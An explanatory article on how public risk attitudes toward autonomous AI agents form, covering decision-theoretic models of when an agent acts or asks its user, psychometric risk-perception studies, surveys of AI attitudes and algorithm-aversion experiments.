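# Public Risk Attitudes Toward Autonomous AI: How They Form and Whether They Should Set Risk Limits

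## What a risk attitude is and what it decides for an AI agent

Public risk attitudes toward autonomous AI are the ways people weigh what they might lose against what they might gain when an AI system acts on its own. Such systems, called AI agents, carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as shopping online, fixing software, sending email and operating a computer much as a person would. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers study how people form these attitudes. Developers and regulators also have to decide how to use them, and above all whether public attitudes should set the limits on the risks a deployed agent may take.

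An AI agent booking a flight finds a cheap, nonrefundable ticket. It can buy the ticket at once or message its user and wait for an answer. Buying at once usually saves money and trouble, but sometimes the user's plans have changed and the user loses the fare. Whether the agent should buy depends on how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be, and how much risk is acceptable for the saving. Past bookings and fare rules provide evidence about the first two but not the third, because two people who agree on the odds and the loss can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

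Professional risk managers treat these questions separately. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment phase, in which someone estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and a later management phase, in which someone decides how much risk is acceptable, usually by weighing it against the benefits. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its guidance for organisations that build or use AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and treats the acceptable level of risk as a separate matter.

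Surveys often use a single question to capture how likely people think failures are, how severe they would be, and whether the benefits justify the risk. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans whether the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who answers 2 may think that failures are common, or that they are rare and terrible, or that the benefits are too small to justify even a modest risk. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) separated some of these judgments. Respondents rated the perceived risk of each of ten applications and, separately, their willingness to adopt it, but one rating covered both likelihood and severity.

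*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (Meier and Song, 2025) suggests what goes into such a rating. The experiment asked 1,352 American adults about one of four hazards (tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or bad air) and randomised the order of the questions. The average answer to "How risky is [hazard]?" was 4.08 out of 5 when the question came first and 3.74 when it came after specific questions about likelihood and consequences. Answers to the specific questions hardly changed whether they came before or after the general one. But ratings of the consequences fell from 3.29 to 2.98 when people had just rated likelihood, while ratings of likelihood stayed at 3.07 in either order. People asked the general question first seem to answer mostly by thinking about the harm, and to consider its likelihood only when reminded. None of the four hazards is an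 AI system, so the size of the shift may differ for AI agents.

*Perceived risk* is how risky a person judges something to be, regardless of the measured rate of harm. A *risk attitude* is how someone weighs possible losses against possible gains when the outcome is uncertain. *Risk tolerance* is the highest level of risk that a person, company or regulator will accept. A rule that an agent may spend up to $200 without asking expresses a risk tolerance, and the person who wrote it drew on both their perception of the risk and their attitude toward it.

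### How far an agent goes without asking

Only some agents face the choice between acting and asking. Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person approving each step, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For agents, it adopts the five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

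Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to the user. An *operator* directs the work, and the agent does only what the user requests or approves. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads and stops to ask about preferences; the user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

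When the user's role falls between operator and observer, and especially when the user is an approver, somebody has to write a rule for which actions justify interrupting the user. The other two roles don't need one, because an agent under an operator never has to decide whether to ask and an agent under an observer has nobody to ask. Feng and colleagues list the rule for when to interrupt as an open problem, because an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action. They also worry about rubber-stamping, where a user who has stopped paying attention approves whatever comes up, which makes asking less safe in practice than in theory.

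Autonomy can be treated as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and metrics, most agents are not fully autonomous.

### What acting and asking are worth

Now put numbers on the flight booking, in units of utility, which is the decision theorist's measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. Acting at once gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 90 otherwise. Asking first gains 2 for certain, since some of the saving disappears during the wait. The standard theory values an action at its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

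EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The average value of acting is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, which is more than 2. An agent that decides by this average alone is *risk-neutral*, and it buys the ticket.

Most people do not choose this way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the evidence, including a widely used test by the economists Holt and Laury. Participants choose ten times between a safe lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rises from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery four times and then switches. Across the versions of the test, between 56 and 81 percent of participants picked the safe lottery more than four times, and only 6 to 15 percent picked it fewer than four times. Binswanger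 offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all of them were somewhat averse to risk, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

People can play safe for two different reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. The first cannot tolerate a second cup, so it is worth little to her. The second would enjoy another cup as much as the first but does not like to gamble away a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can represent either preference only with a utility curve that flattens out. That curve describes the first drinker well but misrepresents the second, who values both cups equally.

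Some common preferences fit no utility curve. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. In terms of expected utility, once the terms shared by each pair of options cancel, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1M) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

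The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory to make room for such people. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it, a decision-maker has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function r, which fixes how much weight a benefit gets when it arrives only in some fraction of cases. For an action with two possible outcomes, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

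where p is the probability of the better outcome. The formula starts from what the person is sure to get at the least and adds the possible improvement, scaled by r(p). The function never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives back ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant.

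With r(p) = p², acting at once is worth −90 + 0.9025 × 100 = 0.25. That is less than 2, so the agent asks. The ticket, the odds and the user's tastes are the same as before. Squaring the probability amounts to judging the action by the worse of two independent tries.

The formula also shows how a risk attitude changes the error rate an agent will accept. Acting beats asking whenever r(p) is above 0.92, so a risk-neutral agent acts if it expects to be wrong less than 8 percent of the time, and a risk-avoidant one only if it expects to be wrong less than about 4.1 percent of the time. At an error rate of 5 percent, the risk-neutral agent would buy the ticket and the risk-avoidant one would ask first. If a better model cut the rate to 3 percent, both would buy it.

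Perceived risk can produce the same behaviour as risk avoidance. A risk-neutral user who believes that the agent gets one purchase in five wrong will value acting at −10 and will want the agent to ask first. Evidence that the true rate is 5 percent should change her mind but not the risk-avoidant user's. Researchers cannot distinguish these two users with a survey that records only whether people want to approve purchases.

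Philosophers still disagree about whether the extra function is needed. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The usual method is to describe outcomes more fully, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure million becomes "nothing, and regret". Critics answer that if any outcome can be redescribed to fit, the theory no longer rules anything out. For Buchak's approach, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the worries that people who reason this way will make plans they later abandon and will sometimes refuse free information. Refusing information would be a problem for an agent whose cautious option is to ask a question. Psychologists also have prospect theory, which describes how people choose without claiming that they choose well. Developers can't wait for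 the dispute to end, because an agent that maximises the average already has a neutral risk attitude, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### One booking or a thousand

A user faces the flight booking once, but the developer's agents may face it a thousand times in a day. If the mistakes are independent, a thousand purchases without asking bring a total of about 5,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 690, while asking every time brings exactly 2,000. With the same cautious r(p) = p² applied to the whole bundle, acting is worth about 4,600. The same risk attitude therefore favors asking when the agent weighs each booking alone, and acting when the developer weighs them all together.

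Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats this as a moral problem as much as a technical one. The right way to frame the choice depends on whether the agent stands in for the individual user or for someone responsible for the combined effect of all agents of its type. The aggregate view also depends heavily on the bookings' outcomes being independent. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, and if all thousand bookings succeeded or failed together, the cautious value of acting would drop to 250 and asking would again be the better choice.

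### When the loss falls on someone else

In the cases so far, the user has borne every loss, which makes it natural to let the user choose the agent's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss whether an agent should be a proxy, which copies its user's risk attitude, or a tool, which comes with one that the developer has fixed. They also point out that many actions affect other people. An agent's e-mail can harm its recipient, and a self-driving car that puts its passenger's punctuality first can endanger everyone else on the road.

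In a variant of the example, the agent is about to send a complaint accusing a contractor of overcharging. The odds and total stakes are the same, but of the 90 lost in a mistake, 80 now falls on the contractor and 10 on the user. For the user alone, acting gains 10 or loses 10, and it is worth 8.05 even with the cautious r(p) = p². The same careful user who wanted to approve a plane ticket will therefore let the agent send the accusation without asking. If the contractor's loss is counted too, acting is again worth only 0.25, so the agent should ask.

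A limit for society therefore cannot simply be the average of users' settings, because those settings leave out losses that users do not bear. The contractor, for example, never chose the agent and gets no share of its gains. NIST notes that the communities an AI system may harm are not always its direct users, and Kieslich and colleagues give a legal example in which one party to a dispute takes advice from an AI system and the other has to deal with the consequences. Agents can also harm others without making a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that if many agents take more risk than most people would, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to gamble to keep up, much as a careful driver has to speed when all the surrounding traffic does.

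NIST's framework leaves risk tolerance to laws, professional norms and each organisation's judgement. Clatterbuck and colleagues report a stricter rule proposed by Buchak: anyone who decides for several people at once, or for a person whose risk attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. To apply this rule to AI agents, a regulator would need to know what attitudes people hold toward them and then judge which are reasonable.

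## Rating studies of perceived risk, from nuclear power to AI

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to calculate how much risk a society accepts by looking at what it already does. His article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* compared activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electric power. For each one he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and measured the benefit by the money people spent on the activity or earned from it. He concluded that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times as much risk from an activity that is twice as valuable. He also found that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they have little choice about, such as the power supply.

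Starr relied on *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from people's actual choices. This method works only if those choices reflect an informed balance of risk and benefit, which Starr assumed society had reached by trial and error. But people may live with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot afford to avoid it, and a new technology has no record to study. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues raised objections of this kind in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They studied *stated preferences* instead, by asking people directly what they would choose or accept. Their study founded the psychometric paradigm, which explains perceived risk through ratings of a hazard's qualities.

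### From ratings to two axes

The participants in 1978 were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. They rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles, surgery and food colouring. One group ranked the items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. A second group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable.

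Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Four were whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm through skill or care, whether death comes at once or later, and whether the risk is new. Two were how well the people exposed to the risk understand it and how well scientists understand it. The other three were whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

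The researchers averaged each rating over all the participants, which gave a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns, one per quality. Many of the columns are correlated. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with American participants in 2013, and their averages show the pattern. Nuclear power scored 5.97 for killing many people at once, 5.28 for dread and 5.71 for being fatal, while bicycles scored 2.33, 1.61 and 3.42. A reader can make a fair guess at a hazard's scores on two of these qualities from its score on the third.

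Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace many columns with a few composite scores that preserve as much of the variation between the hazards as possible. Two scores were enough for the nine qualities. Researchers came to call the first *dread*, which combines qualities including catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and lack of control. They called the second *unknown risk*, which combines qualities including being new, unobservable and poorly understood. Plotting the hazards on these two scores shows which ones people think of in similar ways.

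Slovic summarised a decade of this work, which had by then covered 81 hazards, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Dread was the more important axis. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the original 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Researchers still dispute whether laypeople were making an error or applying different values.

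### Accidents as signals

Slovic also used the two axes to explain why some accidents have effects far out of proportion to their death tolls. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it brought stricter regulation, higher costs and strong opposition to the whole industry. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance outside the families affected. Slovic argued that people treat an accident as information about the danger. Everybody understands how trains crash, so one more crash hardly changes anyone's estimate of the risk, but a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that the operators do not have it under control and that something much worse may follow. Slovic called this capacity to signal further danger "signal potential", and it is greatest for hazards high on both dread and unknown risk.

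The idea applies to AI agents, and polls taken after AI incidents can help to test it. An agent that wrongly deletes one company's files does limited damage. But if thousands of other companies use the same model, the mistake is also evidence about how it might behave for them, whereas one careless employee's mistake is not evidence about other employees in this way. A strong public reaction to a small accident can therefore be reasonable, for a reason that a count of the losses so far leaves out.

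### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the 30 items and nearly all of the original instructions. They recruited 83 US residents online and dropped eight who failed attention checks. Of the 75 who remained, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. The hazards ranked in much the same order as in the 1970s, with a rank correlation between the two studies of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the averaged ratings of the nine qualities, 84 percent compared with 80 percent in 1978.

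The content of the factors did shift between 1978 and 2013. The rating for gut-level dread contributed about equally to both factors in 1978, but almost entirely to the dread factor by 2013. Lack of control and involuntary exposure had also moved toward that factor. Nuclear power, once extreme on both factors, had fallen to tenth place on unknown risk, while vaccinations had risen on both. Because both studies had so few participants, Fox-Glassman and Weber treat these changes as rough impressions.

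In their results, dread and unknown risk together explained 60 percent of the variation in average perceived risk. Perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unknown risk, which complicates the common belief that people fear whatever they do not understand. Participants rated handguns, nuclear power and smoking as the three riskiest items, and handguns and smoking are familiar causes of death.

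Thirty hazards is a small sample for deriving general axes. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence, on the same nine qualities. More than 2,300 people rated the qualities and another 1,506 rated overall risk. The nine qualities still explained about 82 percent of the variation in average perceived risk, but the two axes were less well supported. The first component resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, but the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge were also at least as closely tied to the first component as to the second. Dread therefore looks like a stable feature of how people rate hazards, while unknown risk depends more on which hazards a researcher includes.

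### Risks and benefits of 71 AI scenarios

Most studies of AI use the paradigm's rating scales without the full list of qualities. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of scenarios, with 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely each was to come true, how risky and how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall, which the researchers call its value. After quality checks, the sample had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany and the Netherlands.

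The public gave the scenarios an average of 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value on scales from −100 to +100, while the experts gave them 19, 15 and −4. These averages depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and several were grim. In PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner leaves open whether the negative ratings come from German culture or from the choice of topics. Comparisons between scenarios and between the two groups are more informative than the averages. The table gives ratings from the study by Brauner and colleagues for seven scenarios that involve some independent action.

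| In ten years, AI … | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: risk | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | −34.5 | 59.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 4.9 | 60.5 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 | −11.1 | 50.0 |
| autonomously takes off, flies, and lands airplanes | 37.0 | 14.2 | −7.2 | −13.0 | 43.5 |
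| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 52.8 | −10.4 | −28.7 | 50.0 | −5.6 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 64.6 | −26.0 | −43.3 | 39.5 | −12.3 |

The public rated the risk of an AI that diagnoses patients at 21 and the risk of one that decides on their treatment at 46. Among experts the difference was only eight points. The public's 25-point difference may come from autonomy, since the second system makes a decision that a doctor would otherwise make. It may also arise because a treatment can injure a patient directly. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes the degree of autonomy but keeps the task the same.

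Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each contribute to overall value. When they compared people, using each person's average over the scenarios they saw, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts. They conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. The gap is much smaller in a comparison of scenarios, using each scenario's average rating. Benefit then counts about 1.4 times as much as risk for the public and 1.6 times as much for experts, and the weight on risk is nearly the same in both groups. So experts who see AI as riskier than their colleagues do are not much more negative about it overall, but experts rate riskier scenarios lower by about as much as the public does.

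*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion article by the same researchers on the public's ratings, found no significant relation between how likely people thought a scenario was and how they valued it. This resembles the result of the question-order experiment on tornadoes and lead, where people asked for a general risk rating seemed to think mainly about the harm. The resemblance is limited because participants in the German study rated how likely a technology was to arrive, and a person can be sure that self-driving cars are coming without having any opinion on how often they will crash.

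In the German study, people who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between risk and benefit across their 30 hazards. This may be because they had different people rate the two, while in the German study the same person rated both within seconds. Someone who dislikes an idea may rate it as risky, useless and bad without weighing its risks and benefits. Brauner and colleagues similarly attribute the pattern to a desire for consistency. The choice of items could also explain the difference, because the German study included some, such as the destruction of humanity, that are bad in every way.

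### Values and groups

Ratings of scenarios do not explain why two people who read the same scenario disagree. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed one explanation in the early 1980s. Their cultural theory of risk holds that people fear the hazards that threaten their preferred way of organising society. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested the theory on AI in the spring of 2021 with 3,524 US adults and 425 students in an online master's programme, most of whom worked in computing.

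The survey measured four values, with four questions for each. Individualists want people to look after themselves with little interference. Egalitarians want more equality between groups. Risk-averse people avoid risks in daily life, and techno-sceptics distrust new technology and the companies behind it. A statistical model of the public sample related these values, along with age, sex, income, politics and other background characteristics, to five opinions: whether AI would benefit the respondent, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be carefully managed, and whether the government should regulate it.

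Adding the four values to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 13 to 27 percent for expected personal benefit, from 8 to 20 percent for opinions on government regulation, and from 9 to 24 percent for opinions on careful management. The share hardly changed for support for using AI, rising from 46 to 47 percent, because the model already included expected benefit, which strongly predicted greater support. Expected benefit had much less influence on opinions about management and regulation.

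Egalitarian and risk-averse people were more supportive of AI in this study, although they had tended to be more sceptical in earlier studies of other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated decisions to weaken existing hierarchies. Risk-averse respondents were somewhat more supportive of AI once the model accounted for techno-scepticism and background, so developers should be wary of using a person's general caution, such as wearing seat belts or saving money, to infer how much freedom that person wants to give an agent. The link between techno-scepticism and attitudes to AI is less surprising than it looks, because one of the questions measuring techno-scepticism asked whether new technologies make the respondent uncomfortable, which is close to asking for an opinion of AI. The survey also predates ChatGPT and today's agents.

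In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) instead looked for groups of people with similar answers. They analyzed 5,255 usable responses from a Pew Research Center survey of US adults conducted in August 2024. Nine questions covered concern about bias, impersonation, privacy, inaccurate information, lost human connection and lost jobs, along with general excitement, trust in AI for important decisions, and regulation. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimates the groups that best account for the responses.

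The researchers sorted adults into four groups. The largest, 42.8 percent of adults, were mostly "very concerned" about all six dangers. Another 29.1 percent were "extremely concerned" about nearly everything, and 17.5 percent were "somewhat concerned". The remaining 10.6 percent gave scattered answers and were the most trusting of AI and the most excited about it. Age, sex, education, income, race, region and politics together did very little to predict which group someone belonged to. The clearest difference was that men had about twice the odds of women of being in the small, least worried group rather than the largest one.

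Three of the groups differ mainly in how far along the same scale people placed their answers, though Rafe and colleagues describe the groups as different in kind. Some respondents choose the end of any scale. The most alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems than other groups did. The researchers take this as evidence of a worldview that covers many hazards, but a habit of giving strong answers would produce much the same result. The number of groups is also partly a judgement. Adding a fifth improved the statistical fit, but the researchers rejected it because it held only 1.5 percent of the sample. Even so, the survey shows how few people an average describes. A limit on AI agents that matched the average level of concern would look reckless to more than a quarter of Americans and overcautious to about a tenth.

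### Where autonomous AI falls on the axes

Writers on AI often place it high on both dread and unknown risk. Rafe and colleagues, for example, call AI a typical case of a new hazard that people feel unable to control, but the survey they analysed did not ask about newness or control. Brauner and colleagues measured the perceived risks and benefits of autonomous systems, but not the qualities that define dread and unknown risk. Hussain and colleagues did collect ratings of those qualities for "artificial intelligence", but they finished in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Because people rated only that general term, the ratings also cannot be used to compare a chatbot with an agent that has access to a bank account.

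In a more recent study, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on overall risk and on nine qualities. In the April 2025 survey, generative AI scored 4.50 out of 7 for unknown risk, well above the next hazard, sharing information on social media, at 3.56. It scored 4.39 for dread, only slightly above the average of the seven hazards and below malware, identity theft and stolen passwords. The researchers classify generative AI as high in both dread and unknown risk, but the scores support the unknown-risk classification much more strongly.

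Generative AI fell in the corner that is supposed to mark frightening technologies, yet the same workers gave it an overall risk of 3.94, the second lowest of the seven. Stolen passwords scored 6.34. The definition that participants read may partly explain the low rating, since it described software that produces text, images and video but did not mention software that spends money or deletes files.

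These studies therefore don't establish where AI agents specifically would fall on either scale, but their position can be estimated from the qualities of the risk. Agents are new, and their mistakes can go unnoticed for some time, which would put them high on unknown risk. Their position on dread should depend on who does the rating. A user who lets an agent book flights has chosen the risk and can usually stop the agent, while a contractor whom an agent falsely accuses did not choose the risk and cannot stop the agent. A survey of users alone would probably find less dread than one that also included people affected by other people's agents.

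### What averaging does to the numbers

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg spent years criticising the psychometric paradigm for its use of averages. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he argued that the qualities it measures explain only around 20 percent of the variation in individuals' ratings of perceived risk, although studies of averages routinely report 70 or 80 percent. He also objected that dread is an emotional reaction to a risk, so it may be a result of perceiving a hazard as risky rather than a cause.

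A simple model shows how averaging can produce such a gap. Suppose that ratings of risk vary for two reasons. Part of the variation, S, comes from real differences between hazards that the qualities capture. The rest, P, comes from personal differences and chance, unrelated to the qualities. If a researcher averages the ratings of n people for each hazard, the personal part shrinks by a factor of n, and the share explained becomes

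S / (S + P/n)

If P is three times as large as S, the qualities explain 25 percent of the variation in single ratings and 96 percent of the variation in the averages of 75 people. Averaging raises the percentage by removing most of the variation that the qualities don't explain, without making any individual's ratings more predictable.

Defenders of the paradigm reply that averaging across people is useful when the question is about hazards. They argue that explaining why the public worries more about nuclear power than about bicycles requires removing personal differences, just as climate scientists average out the weather. In *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005) analysed people, hazards and qualities together without averaging first. They found dimensions much like dread and unknown risk, along with differences between people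 that averages would have hidden. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept part of the criticism and say that averages probably make individuals look more consistent than they are.

Both sides are right about their own question. Dread helps to predict which technologies will alarm the public, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular user will be alarmed. The Italian data illustrate the second point for AI. Carbone and colleagues compared people's answers about one hazard at a time, so differences between hazards could not strengthen the correlations. The correlation between dread and overall risk ranged from 0.26 for social media to 0.47 for generative AI, which means that dread explained between 7 and 22 percent of the variation, close to Sjöberg's figure. Unknown risk explained almost none of it.

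In the German study, risk and benefit together explained 96.3 percent of the variation in the public's judgements of value between the 71 topics, with each topic's ratings averaged over roughly 230 people. They explained 81.9 percent of the variation between people, with each person's ratings averaged over 15 scenarios. Among the experts, the figures were 91.6 percent between topics and 54.7 percent between people, so nearly half of the variation between experts must come from something else, such as moral objections, trust in the companies involved, or chance. Brauner and colleagues do not report how well one person's ratings of risk and benefit predict the value that the same person gives to a single scenario, but the figure would almost certainly be lower. The 96.3 percent therefore does not measure how much of any one person's opinion of an AI agent comes down to risk and benefit.

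### From a rating to a limit

Designers and regulators can use these ratings to identify which qualities of a risk deserve attention. Across the studies, people respond to whether a harm could be catastrophic, whether those exposed chose the risk and can control it, and what they expect to gain. An error rate doesn't measure any of these, so people can react very differently to two agents that each fail once in a thousand tasks if one drafts letters and the other decides on medical treatment.

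Turning such ratings into a risk limit for an agent is much harder. The 1978 study tried to derive an acceptable level of risk by asking participants who found a hazard too risky how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier by how much. The researchers then divided the perceived risk by the average answer. In the 2013 replication, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and needed to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of 50 / 7.9, or about 6.3.

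The result's unit is one tenth of the perceived risk of whichever item a participant thought least dangerous, so despite its apparent precision, nobody can convert it into deaths per mile, let alone wrong purchases per thousand. Some of the values also seem implausible as policy. Handguns, which participants rated the riskiest of the 30 items at 77, came out as acceptable at almost their present level of risk, while skiing, at 29, needed to be 12 times safer.

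The relationship between benefit and tolerated risk also failed to replicate. In 1978 people tolerated somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had predicted, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. In 2013 both correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer had fallen from about half to about a quarter. Fox-Glassman and Weber think many of the hazards had become safer, although the two samples also differed. The AI studies have not tried to calculate an acceptable level of risk. A score of 37 for an AI that flies airplanes means that people lean toward calling it risky, but they might accept no more than one crash in a million flights or no more than one in a billion. Researchers would have to include crash rates in the question to learn which limit people want.

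## Experiments comparing mistakes by machines with mistakes by people

People who rate an AI pilot as risky may expect it to crash more often than a human pilot, or they may hold it to a stricter standard even if it crashes no more often. Experiments can separate these explanations by using two versions of a story that have the same result and differ only in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Researchers randomly choose which version each participant reads. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change of decision-maker caused the difference.

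Participants may still fill in details that the story leaves out. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, told about 240 people that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the permissibility of the human's role at 4.33 and the program's at 2.80, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. But participants were not told how well either would decide, so they may have rated the program lower because they expected it to make worse decisions.

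In later studies of medical and military decisions, Bigman and Gray told participants the outcome. Participants still thought it less appropriate for a machine to decide, even when the decision turned out well. A belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel partly explained this objection. The objection weakened when the machine only advised a human or when the researchers made the machine's expertise very prominent. Someone can object in this way and still believe that the machine makes fewer mistakes, just as someone may want a jury to decide a criminal case even if a statistical formula would convict fewer innocent people.

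### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), whose algorithms were simple statistical models, unlike today's AI agents. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates.

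One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The expected bonus was $1.78 for people who chose the model and $1.38 for people who chose their own forecasts.

People who skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. Those who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49 and were much less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Seeing the model perform also made participants less likely to bet on it when the task was to predict how many airline passengers each US state had, although their errors were nearly twice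 as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

The instructions described the model as sophisticated, and participants then watched it miss by an average of about 23 percentile points, so anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts had good reason to lose some confidence in it. But most people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own also had evidence that the model was more accurate. Those who held it to a stricter standard than themselves and bet on their own forecasts anyway could expect to lose money.

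Dietvorst and colleagues also had participants choose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Seeing the model make errors still made people less likely to choose it, but overall they were more willing to choose it over another person's forecasts than over their own. Faith in one's own judgement therefore seems to account for part of the aversion, though this evidence is only suggestive because it compares two separate experiments.

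### When people prefer the machine

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The earlier studies it reviewed had mixed results. People preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes, and were more likely to follow a doctor's advice to have an operation than a computer's. But with logic problems, they agreed more with the same argument when they believed a computer had produced it.

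The findings of appreciation and aversion can be reconciled. In the 2015 experiment, people who had not yet seen the model make a mistake also trusted it more than themselves. The same person could therefore show appreciation at first and aversion after seeing the model make a bad forecast.

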